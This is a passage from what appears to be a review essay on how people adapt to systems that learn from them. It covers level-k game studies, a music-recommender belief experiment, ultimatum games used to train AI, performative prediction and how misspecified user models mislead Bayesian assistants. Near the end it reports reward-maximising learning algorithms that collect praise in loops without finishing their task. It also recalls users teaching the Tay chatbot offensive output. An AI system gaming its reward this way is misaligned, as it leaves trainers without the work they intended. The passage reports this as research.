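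A level-1 player would lean towards Top, which has an average payoff of 4.5, against 3.5 for Bottom. If the only change is that the column player's payoff of 5 rises to 9, the network predicts Left and switches to Top 99% of the time. It responds to the change in the opponent's payoff even though no part of its design is labelled "level 2". ElementaryNet cannot do this because it gives each cell a single score.

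The proof shows that GameNet's first part can do this, but not that training leads it to do so. Its performance without added players makes it plausible that it learns something similar. In any case, a large network that fits strategic people well is not a counterexample to the claim by Çelikok and colleagues, because it may have fitted them by becoming a higher-level model itself. Only a network whose inputs include the other player's payoffs can become one, and a passive user model has no such input.

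### A negotiation game

People might think about others more, or less, in a setting that looks like a real task than in an abstract matrix game. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, used a game played on a board of coloured squares. Players can trade chips, then spend chips that match the squares' colours to move towards a goal. Two proposers each offer a trade to a responder, who can accept one offer or neither. A proposer can see the responder's chips but not the rival proposer's. The researchers recruited 69 people to play 15 rounds each and trained their proposer models on games in which all three players were human.

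The "reflexive" model scores each possible offer mainly by what it would give the proposer and the responder, and assigns higher probability to offers with higher scores. The strategic models use the same kind of score but also account for the chance that the responder will accept. The more elaborate ones estimate this chance by predicting what the rival is likely to offer. The table shows the log loss on new offers, here using natural logarithms rather than base 2. The last two columns show how many more points the model's highest-scoring offer would have earned the proposer than the person's actual offer.

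| What the proposer in the model thinks about | Loss, first test group | Loss, second test group | Excess greed, first group | Excess greed, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 3.73 | 3.69 | n/a | n/a |
| Own options only (reflexive) | 3.00 | 3.02 | 44 | 60 |
| The responder | 2.84 | 2.93 | 14 | 23 |
| The responder and the rival | 2.75 | 2.91 | 10 | 11 |
| The responder, the rival, and the rival's view of the proposer | 2.75 | 2.90 | 2 | 9 |

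Only the first of the two test groups came from the same pool of people as the training data. In that group, adding reasoning about the responder to the model improved the loss significantly, and so did adding reasoning about the rival. The last step made no significant difference, although it required far more computation, which grows exponentially with the number of levels. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that beyond a certain point more sophisticated models are not worth the extra computation.

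Extra flexibility probably doesn't explain why the strategic models fit better. They have no more weights to fit to the proposers' choices than the reflexive model, and their predictions of the responder come from a separate model trained on responders' decisions. The model that adds the rival fitted better even though it used the simpler strategic model's weights unchanged.

As in the matrix games, the simple reflexive model achieves most of the best model's improvement over random guessing, with 74% in the first group and 85% in the second. But its errors all tend in one direction, because it has no term for the risk that the responder will refuse. It can account for generous offers only by treating proposers as generous people, and the offers it rates most likely are still much too greedy.

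This bias had practical consequences when Ficici and Pfeffer built computer players that always made the offer a human was most likely to make, according to their models. Across 45 game situations, new participants accepted about 7 offers from the reflexive player, 20 from the one that modelled the responder, and 26 from the one that also modelled the rival. Human proposers in the same situations had about 25 offers accepted. The researchers had picked situations in which the computer players would make different offers, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary play. Even so, a model with a slightly worse average log loss can be badly wrong about important choices.

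### Repeated play

People who play the same opponent many times can also learn, which makes their levels harder to identify. A player who does well may have understood the opponent or just repeated whatever worked.

Hedden and Zhang (2002), in *What Do You Think I Think You Think?*, separated these possibilities by controlling the opponent. The participant and the opponent took turns deciding whether to stay in the current cell of a payoff table or move to the next, and the participant moved first and last. A myopic opponent compared the current cell only with the next one. A predictive opponent also considered what the participant would do at the last move. Most participants began with a fairly simple model of the opponent, treating it as myopic. Those who faced a predictive opponent gradually learned to anticipate its choices, though not all did.

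A second line of research compares learning rules in the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns credits by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't. Three rules for the employee differ in how much they represent about the employer:

- **Reward learning** repeats whichever action has paid off in the past and contains no opponent at all.
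- **Fictitious play** tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
- **Influence learning** also takes into account that the employer is learning from the employee. Someone who has just shirked expects an inspection to become more likely, and so has a reason to work next time.

*Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty, 2008) introduced the influence model and looked for brain activity that tracked its variables. According to the review article *The social brain*, the model accounted for people's choices better than the two simpler rules did. An influence learner resembles the viewer who withholds a "like", since both expect the other side to change its behaviour in response to theirs.

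A recent replication suggests that the influence model's advantage can be very small. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026), 122 people, 49 of them with brain damage, played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was an algorithm that they believed was another person. The researchers fitted the models to choices and response times, and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit, penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The influence model averaged 306.28, reward learning 307.42 and fictitious play 308.37.

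A difference of 1.14 makes the influence model roughly 1.8 times as probable as reward learning for an average participant, which is weak evidence after 150 choices. The evidence looks overwhelming when added up over 122 people, but only if one assumes that the same model is right for everyone. A scientist studying people in general can pool evidence this way, but an assistant trying to understand one user has only that user's choices. Even so, players who relied more on influence learning earned more, with a correlation of 0.52.

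Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, found a much clearer result with variants of rock-paper-scissors. In their model, a level-0 player favours recently used actions, and higher-level players respond to the levels below. Players also keep estimating their opponent's level and adjust to it. Across 553 people and nine versions of the experiment, this model fit people's play better than reward learning, fictitious play and influence learning. The artificial opponents in some versions followed a simplified form of the same model, which could have biased the comparison in its favour, but it also fit clearly better when both players were human.

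Levels are much easier to identify here than in the inspection game, perhaps because rock-paper-scissors has three actions instead of two. Suppose the opponent seems likely to repeat paper. A level-1 player then picks scissors, and a level-2 player, expecting scissors, picks rock, so a single choice can distinguish three levels. With only two actions, different rules must often lead to the same choice. Even with three actions, a level-3 player picks paper, just as a level-0 player does, so telling them apart requires looking at the rounds before and after.

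### The same game, with and without an opponent in mind

In all of these studies the participants knew, or believed, that they had an opponent. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, tested what happens when people face the same opponent without knowing it. They told participants in one condition that they were playing hide-and-seek against other players, and in the other that they were choosing between two slot machines. In fact, an algorithm placed the reward in both conditions, and the choices and feedback were equivalent.

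Participants played games with four algorithms. One chose at random, picking one option with 65% probability. The other three learned from the participant's choices. The depth-0 learner tracked how often the participant picked each option, the depth-1 learner treated the participant as a depth-0 learner, and the depth-2 learner treated the participant as a learner of depth 0 or 1. Each game lasted 60 rounds, with 1.3 seconds per choice, and the analysis covered 26 people.

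Participants made 1.79 more correct choices than wrong ones per game in hide-and-seek, and 1.28 fewer at the slot machines. These margins are small, equivalent to being right 51.5% and 48.9% of the time, but the difference between the conditions was statistically significant. It was largest against the depth-1 learner. Against the random algorithm, where thinking about an opponent doesn't help, the description of the game made no difference.

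The researchers then fitted fourteen models to each person's choices. In hide-and-seek, models that include reasoning about an opponent's beliefs were almost certainly more common among participants than models that don't. The depth-2 learner was the most common single model, about twice as common as depth 1, while depth 3 hardly occurred. When the same people played the slot machines, the analysis gave a 96% probability that lower-level models, which include no such reasoning, were more common.

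This result qualifies the claim that simple models cannot fit people who face a strategic partner, because they can when people don't realise that the partner is strategic. Those people then lose to a system that is learning about them. Devaine and colleagues note that the participants could in principle have learned the right responses from the pattern of wins and losses alone, but they hardly improved over the 60 rounds.

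The experiment's sample was small, and everyone played hide-and-seek first, so they may have been more tired at the slot machines. But tiredness would probably have hurt them against the random algorithm too, and it didn't. The researchers acknowledge a more serious possibility, that people assumed slot machines do not react to customers and would have done better with a hint that these ones did. But this is close to what the experiment was meant to show, since what people assume about a system determines which model fits them.

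### Do people keep the same level?

If levels describe how people think, a person who reasons two steps ahead in one game should do something similar in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this by estimating the same people's levels in two families of games. They found no correlation between people's levels in the two families. Even knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the second. Levels were fairly consistent within only one of the families, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally failed to predict them.

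This is a serious objection to treating a level as a personal trait, but it weakens the comparisons between models much less. D'Eon and colleagues were predicting how a whole group of people would choose in each game, so their finding that a network without strategic reasoning fits poorly does not depend on each person staying at one level.

A good theory should also predict some of the movement between levels, because the right level to play depends on the opponent. A level-2 response is a mistake against someone at level 0, for example. Buergi and colleagues switched opponents between levels 0, 1 and 2 in blocks of 40 rounds, without telling participants whether the opponent had changed. On average, people beat chance against all three, though by less as the opponent's level rose, and about 78% of them had inferred the correct level, according to the model. A researcher who estimated one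 fixed level for each person would have found the estimates unstable because people were adapting successfully.

Difficulty is another source of instability. Zhu and colleagues found that people follow their expected payoffs less closely in some games than in others, partly because of features of the payoff table. Choices were noisier when a game took more steps of reasoning to solve or had unequal payoffs, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, participants took longer over games that were more complex by these measures and felt less sure of their answers, although both correlations were below 0.25.

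Once the model allowed for differences in noise, changes in level explained little more. A model that put every player at level 2, but let the players' own noise and their expectations about opponents' noise vary by game, reached 96% completeness. Letting the mixture of levels vary as well raised this to 97%. Part of what looks like a change of level may therefore be a change in how hard the game is. This doesn't fully answer the objection from Georganas and colleagues, which concerns individuals across different kinds of game, because Zhu and colleagues studied only small matrix games and averaged over participants.

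The evidence supports using a level to describe how someone plays a particular game against a particular opponent, but gives little reason to expect the same level in other games or against other opponents. A chemist who anticipates a rival's moves in a negotiation may still respond to a drug-design assistant one molecule at a time, without planning ahead. To find out, the assistant would need evidence of how she responds to it. A test of her strategic ability in another setting would be a poor substitute.

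## Whether people adapt to systems that learn from them

Experiments with human opponents do not settle how people treat a recommender or an assistant. Users rarely know how such a system works, and many may never think about what it will do next. In several recent experiments, researchers changed what people believed about a system that learns from them and recorded whether they behaved differently.

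### The music-player experiment

The most thorough test comes from Cen and colleagues, whose survey turned up the people who ignore content they like. They start from two formulas. Let U(Z, B) be how much a person gets out of song Z when they respond with behaviour B, such as skipping it, or listening to the end and pressing "like". A naive person picks whatever is best right now:

naive response to Z = the B that maximises U(Z, B)

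A strategic person picks a policy π, a rule for responding to every song, that is best over all T songs to come:

strategic policy = the π that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

The expectation E depends on A, the algorithm that the person believes is choosing the songs, because earlier responses may influence later songs. A does not have to match the real algorithm. The naive formula contains neither A nor T, and the two formulas agree when there is only one song to come (T = 1). If people behave differently when only A or only T changes, they can't all be naive.

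The researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and recruited 750 people online. They excluded 93 for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. They told half of the participants that the study was testing an algorithm that would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that its purpose was to learn what music the general population likes. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before a second five minutes, the researchers split each half into three groups. They told one that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no information. The player drew every song at random from the same pool, whatever participants did, so the six groups differed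 only in what they believed.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Clicks on other controls | Average time per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read that likes count more, against no information | +2.9 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Read that listening time counts more, against no information | −3.0 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
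| Expected recommendations, against did not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 | about 18% shorter |

Participants who had read that likes count more liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that listening time counts more. That is 1.8 times as many, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 1.9.

A passive model cannot produce either effect. Random assignment gave the six groups the same mix of tastes, apart from chance, and the random draw gave them the same mix of songs. A passive model therefore predicts the same average number of likes in every group. The effect of the information shows that responses also depend on what people think the algorithm uses. The effect of expecting recommendations suggests that responses depend on whether people have anything to gain later. But neither effect requires a level-2 user, because someone who thinks of the player as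 a mechanism that counts likes would respond in the same way.

Even a model that took the actual algorithm as input would have predicted no differences between the groups, because all six faced the same algorithm, which picked songs at random. The model must include what users believe about the algorithm, which can change with a news story or a line of text on a settings page without any change to the code.

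One result fits the strategic formula poorly. People who expect no recommendations gain nothing by steering the algorithm, so for them the strategic formula should reduce to the naive one, and information about the algorithm should make no difference. Yet Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the information affected these participants less. They may have carried over habits from real platforms, wanted the study to get an accurate picture of public taste, or done what the instructions seemed to ask for.

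Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenter cannot be the main explanation. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Participants who expected recommendations clicked more on the other controls, although the instructions never mentioned those clicks. Participants who read about listening time also pressed "like" less often, although nobody had mentioned likes to them. Expecting recommendations also led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with only 1.3 more among older participants.

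These arguments are more convincing for the incentive than for the information. A person who has just read that likes count more may press "like" just to comply, and one who reads that listening time counts more may take this as a hint that likes don't matter. The incentive could also have worked by making the study more interesting, but the recommendations themselves seem to have been at least part of the reason. Frequent Spotify users, who presumably care more about good recommendations, added 4.7 likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, against 1.5 for infrequent users.

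### Training an AI to make fair offers

People also change their behaviour when doing so costs them money. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject low ones.

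In the first experiment, 213 participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, which gave them between $1 and $6. Half of the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants who were told about training rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did (p = 0.01), but the two groups did not differ on fair offers. The gap for unfair offers was about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the test statistics.

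A second experiment added a group of 107 people who believed they were training an AI that only others would meet. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people who had heard nothing about training, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. However, the stakes were tiny: participants earned 5% of the payoff from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

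As with the music player, the groups behaved differently when faced with the same items, which a passive model rules out. But a model of a far-sighted, selfish user also can't explain why people trained an AI for others, since they had nothing to gain. Adding a concern for other people to the model could explain their behaviour, but two later studies suggest that this change is not enough.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. When the researchers invited participants back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI earlier kept up their changed behaviour, apparently out of habit. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), the university's account of the study, Kool cautions that participants may not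 be thinking about future consequences at all: "They could just be taking the easy way out."

The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested this suspicion by having the AI learn how to respond to offers instead of how to make them. Accepting a low offer earns a person money now, and also later if they propose splits to the AI, because it will have learned to accept low offers. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they were relying more on intuition than on deliberate planning.

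So people can change their behaviour because a system is learning from them, even when they haven't worked out what the system will do. A passive model doesn't predict this change. A model of a careful planner does, but it wrongly predicts that people will accept the low offers in the 2025 experiments and return to normal once the training ends in the 2024 experiments. The results therefore support the claim that passive models fail, but give less support to the claim that a model of a careful planner would succeed.

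People may change their behaviour simply because they believe a system is predicting them, even when no system is learning from them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 200 people could give up a guaranteed reward and take only a box with uncertain contents. When they believed that an AI had filled the box according to its prediction of their choice, 42% to 45% gave up the guaranteed reward, significantly more than when a random wheel determined the contents.

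### From one algorithm to the next

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) studies how such behaviour affects a platform's data. In its model, the platform announces how it will learn and recommend, and the user then decides how to behave. The platform starts with a list of possible user models and updates its belief in each using Bayes' rule.

Strategic users can help a platform by giving it information it would otherwise miss, as long as the platform keeps the same algorithm and its interests are close enough to theirs. Problems arise when the platform uses the data for something else, such as training a different algorithm, because the same users would behave differently under that algorithm. Adding more user models to the platform's list normally improves its performance, but it can also lower its payoff. For example, a platform that learns only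 from likes might start to learn from how long people linger on each post. Users who notice may scroll past posts they would have enjoyed, so the platform loses both their attention and an accurate signal of what they like.

Ordinary product tests are vulnerable to the same problem. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new recommendation algorithm and finds that people click "like" more often. Users may like the new recommendations less and be clicking more to steer the algorithm elsewhere, so the platform could be wrong to conclude that the recommendations are better.

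The general form of this argument is the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated from past data how people spend, save and hire, then held these estimates fixed while they varied the policy. In the standard example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the relationship no longer holds.

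For a recommender, the policy is the algorithm and the unreliable estimate is the probability of a "like". Past data can still be useful, but the critique implies that a modeller should look for quantities that stay the same when the policy changes, such as tastes, and model separately how people form their expectations. How much this matters depends on how strongly people react, as the earlier calculation of a passive model's excess loss showed.

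### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changes in behaviour by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this is enough. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and thereby makes default more likely. Write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Retraining then means

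next θ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If

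ε < γ / β

retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. With γ/β = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, for example, the distance at least halves every time. In plain terms, people have to react weakly compared with how firmly the data pin down the best model. If any of the assumptions fails, there is no guarantee of convergence, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes.

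Perdomo and colleagues give an example where retraining never settles. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0. Something similar could happen with likes. If a recommender relies heavily on likes, users hold back from pressing "like". Likes then carry little information, so the retrained model stops using them. Users press "like" freely again, which makes likes informative, and the next model relies on them once more.

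Even when retraining does settle, the result may not be the best available model, as in another of their examples, where a recommender displays how likely the user is to enjoy each video. Suppose people would watch 70% of cooking videos and 30% of sports videos if they saw no scores. The model predicts 50% + θ for cooking and 50% − θ for sports, and displaying these scores shifts what people watch by a fifth of θ in the same direction. A model trained on data without scores has θ = 0.2. Retraining raises it to 0.24, then to 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. At that point, people watch 75% of cooking videos, as the model predicts.

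This model is perfectly calibrated, but a model with θ = 0.33 has the lowest average squared error, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable model. It predicts 83% for cooking videos when people watch only 77%. The exaggerated scores make people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and the best model are close together if the loss is strongly convex and people react weakly. Retraining is a reasonable remedy in that case.

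But the best model in this sense is not necessarily good for users, as the one that exaggerates its scores shows. A stable model is not necessarily good for them either. If a recommender has learned that the viewer who fears a flood of cat videos will give no likes, it predicts her perfectly, but she would still prefer a system she could answer honestly.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges for a broader class of problems, and can converge faster, when it also uses data from earlier rounds. The theory still assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times, which the experiments call into question. In the music-player experiment, the same algorithm produced different data depending on a few sentences of instructions, and in the ultimatum games, training changed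 how people behaved afterwards. If beliefs and habits matter this much, D(θ) has to include them, and a model that was stable last year may not be stable now, even though nobody has changed it.

### Users who exaggerate their differences

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, ask which users have most reason to adapt. In their model, the recommender commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. New users then watch a variety of content, and afterwards receive recommendations based on what they watched. If the recommender assumes that people simply watch what they like, users do best by accentuating their differences from other groups. Members of a minority watch content typical of their group even when they don't enjoy it, and may avoid mainstream content that they do enjoy.

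A small example shows why. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority, and the recommender assumes the following habits.

| | Watches a mainstream video | Watches a niche video |
|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 90% | 20% |
| Minority user | 60% | 80% |

A minority user who watches one video of each kind raises the recommender's probability that she belongs to the minority from 10% to 23%. If she skips the mainstream video, the probability rises to 64%. She may therefore skip it even if she would have enjoyed it, because later recommendations matter more to her than one video.

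Haupt and colleagues find that this behaviour can reduce users' overall welfare and that it harms other members of the same group. The example suggests one way it could harm them. Suppose most minority users start to avoid mainstream videos, and the recommender learns from its data that they watch only 10% of them. A minority user who watches one video of each kind is now assigned only a 5% probability of belonging to the minority, so retraining has left her worse off if she behaves naturally.

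These harms arise even though the recommender in the model has the same objective as its users. Haupt and colleagues propose three changes to the recommender. It could recommend minority content more often than the viewing records alone would justify. It could show new users videos that are informative but still likely to please them. Or it could tell users that universally popular content will not affect their recommendations. In the original example, the minority user could then watch both videos and still reach 31%, because only the niche video would count.

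### How common the behaviour is

The music-player experiment measures averages, so it cannot show how many participants adapted. Some may have reacted in opposite ways and cancelled each other out. To estimate the share who adapt, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% described none, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, partly because the question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some of the answers. The researchers also had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. In an online survey about TikTok by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60% said they actively curate their feeds.

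The answers also show that people adapt for opposite reasons. Some use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a platform won't learn about certain interests. Others try to help the platform learn what they like. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. A model that assumed strategic users hide their tastes would be as wrong about this participant as a model that treated users as passive.

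Treiman and colleagues recall a case from outside the laboratory: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. But such cases are weak evidence about ordinary use. According to Cen and colleagues, earlier evidence on users of real recommenders came mainly from self-reports. Their own experiment measured behaviour, but it told participants how the algorithm learned, which real platforms seldom do, and it covered only a few minutes of music. They expect more adaptation on platforms like TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm. Less is known about settings with more at stake, such as news or job markets.

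They call for field experiments to settle the question. A platform could explain to a random half of its users how likes affect their recommendations, then compare how often the two halves use the like button. This would not require changing the algorithm.

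## What an assistant wrongly infers from strategic responses

An assistant that treats its users as passive will predict their behaviour less accurately if they adapt to it. It will also misjudge what they want, because it infers their preferences using the same likelihood that it uses to predict their behaviour.

### Misread likes

Suppose an assistant assumes that people who enjoy cat videos press "like" on 90% of them, and that people who don't enjoy them press it on 20%. Its users actually press it on only 20% and 5%, respectively, because they worry about being shown too many cat videos. One of these users enjoys cat videos, and the assistant initially assigns a 50% probability that she does.

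Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. After each video, the assistant multiplies the odds that she enjoys cat videos by

P(response | enjoys them) / P(response | does not enjoy them)

The assistant assumes that a missing "like" has a probability of 0.1 if she enjoys cat videos and 0.8 if she doesn't. The ratio is 1/8, so even odds that she enjoys them become 1 to 8, a probability of 0.11. The true figures are 0.80 and 0.95, which give a ratio of about 0.84, so the probability should be 0.46.

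| What the viewer does | Assistant's belief that she enjoys cat videos | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| No "like" on one video | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| No "like" on five videos | 0.00003 | 0.30 |
| "Like" on one video | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| "Like" on 4 of 20 videos | about 0.0000000000015 | 0.94 |

The assistant interprets a "like" almost correctly, multiplying the odds by 4.5 instead of 4. Nearly all of its error comes from dividing the odds by 8 for each missing like, instead of by about 1.2. An observer with the right likelihood would also have some doubts after five missing likes, but would recover after a few likes. The expected number of likes from this viewer in twenty videos is four.

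A strong prior does little to prevent this mistake. If the assistant had started out 99% sure that she enjoys cat videos, its belief would still have dropped to 0.3% after five videos without a "like".

### Why more data does not help

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so over a long record the assistant's belief depends on the average logarithm per video. For a viewer who presses "like" 20% of the time, this average is

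0.2 × ln(4.5) + 0.8 × ln(1/8) ≈ −1.36

Each further video therefore divides the odds of enjoyment by about 3.9 on average. The error comes from the ratios, not from chance, so more data doesn't correct it. The assistant applies the same wrong ratios to every new video and becomes more certain of its mistaken conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to any set of hypotheses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the true probabilities P:

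D(P‖Q) = sum over all possible responses of P × ln(P / Q)

The divergence is zero if Q is exactly right, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what people do. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, explains why a Bayesian learner ends up convinced of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if every hypothesis it considers is wrong. The notes credit the general result to Berk (1966), and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends it to much larger families of models.

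In the example, the hypothesis "does not enjoy cat videos" is the closer fit for anyone who presses "like" on fewer than about 58% of cat videos. A viewer who pressed it on half of them would fit neither hypothesis, yet the assistant would eventually become certain that she didn't enjoy them.

The viewer who presses the like button 20% of the time behaves exactly as the assistant expects of someone who dislikes cat videos, so a developer who checked how well the assistant predicts her likes would find nothing wrong. But *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) defines a model as correctly specified only if a single setting of its parameters gives the right probabilities for every action the learner could take. The assistant's hypothesis fails this test because it gives the right probability only while likes steer the feed.

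A misspecified learner can also be very confident for no good reason. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner that considers only two possible probabilities for an event, 20% and 80%. If the true probability is 50%, both are equally wrong. But a 55 to 45 split in 100 observations is enough to make the learner favour one hypothesis by about a million to one, and a split at least that uneven happens more than a third of the time.

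Berk's result assumes that the learner has no influence on the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) finds that when learners' actions affect what they observe, the closest hypothesis depends on those actions. A recommender that has inferred that the viewer dislikes cat videos will show her fewer of them. It then gets less evidence about her taste, and she may also have less reason to hold back.

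The damage from a wrong user model varies widely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small but carefully chosen deviations in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. It also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the error in the goals is at most proportional to the error in the user model. The second result is reassuring when the model is nearly right, but less so when an assistant expects 90% likes and gets 20%, because a large error in the model still allows a large error in the goals.

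*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about what feedback a person could have given, and finds that some of these mistakes do much less harm than others. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is, for their true goal, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

An assistant can learn from unusual behaviour if it knows what causes it. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), people's irrationality did far less harm to a system that knew about it than to one that wrongly assumed the usual noisy-choice rule. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes they can see both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the larger one. Similarly, an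 observer who knew about the viewer's restraint would be 94% sure of her taste after twenty videos.

### Praise and punishment as messages

People often train animals and machines with rewards, and the learner must assume something about what the rewards mean. In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. This works when the reward is a game score, but a person who says "good dog" may mean only that the last step was right.

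In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested which kind of learner people have in mind. They asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The participants saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

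A learner that wants only to collect rewards will look for loops that keep giving them. Suppose a trainer gives a dog praise worth 0.5 for every step towards the house, does nothing when it steps back, and gives treats worth 1 at the door, where the session ends. If the dog values a reward 10% less for every step it has to wait, going in from the last tile is worth 1 to it, whereas pacing back and forth forever is worth about 2.4. The dog therefore never goes in. A trainer who expected this kind of learner would avoid such loops, for example by giving a reward only at the door.

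Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave a positive total reward for walking one six-step loop, which led along the path and back through the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog that improved over eight days. The same loop still earned an average of +0.67 on the last day, although by then the total was positive for only 24 of them.

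*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports these experiments in more detail and adds others. In the original experiment, 35 of 39 participants thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four bits of praise to nothing at all, so they had the information to see that such a loop would appeal to a dog that wanted rewards. The loops appeared whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, such as rubs and shocks, or only verbal ones.

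In each of the last three experiments, 180 people trained real learning algorithms over ten simulated days. Four of the six algorithms tried to maximise reward, and two treated it as a signal of which actions were correct. People managed to teach all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated reward as a signal consistently learned to finish the task. The others tended to collect praise on the path without entering the house, and those that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at the task. The task wasn't too hard for them, since a simulated trainer who gave a large reward for finishing and punished wrong moves could teach all six.

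Participants did not cut back their praise when the learner exploited it. In one of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that plan ahead, which are especially good at exploiting it. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since people in the earlier experiments judged the dog's ability very accurately.

Trainers choose rewards strategically, for their effect on the learner. They seem to expect the learner to look for the meaning of a reward, even after ten days of evidence that it doesn't. A model that treats trainers as passive leaves out this strategy, but a model in which they adapt perfectly to the actual learner would also be wrong.

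Praise also doesn't always mean "that step was correct". In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any step along the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. Trainers may also mean different things by silence. Because some use it as a signal, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that interpret feedback according to the trainer's teaching strategy. The assistant that misread the missing likes would have needed a similar method.

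### False answers that help

A strategic response to a naive system doesn't always make the outcome worse. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) studied people who gave false answers to a program meant to help them. The program used Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest point of an unknown curve. This method estimates the curve and how uncertain that estimate is, then queries the point where the sum of the two is highest, so that it explores unfamiliar regions as well as promising ones.

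The 21 participants could see the true curve and the program's current estimate of it. At each turn, the program picked a point, and the participant could enter any value for the curve's height there. The score was the highest true value found so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers ran the same program on the same curves with truthful answers.

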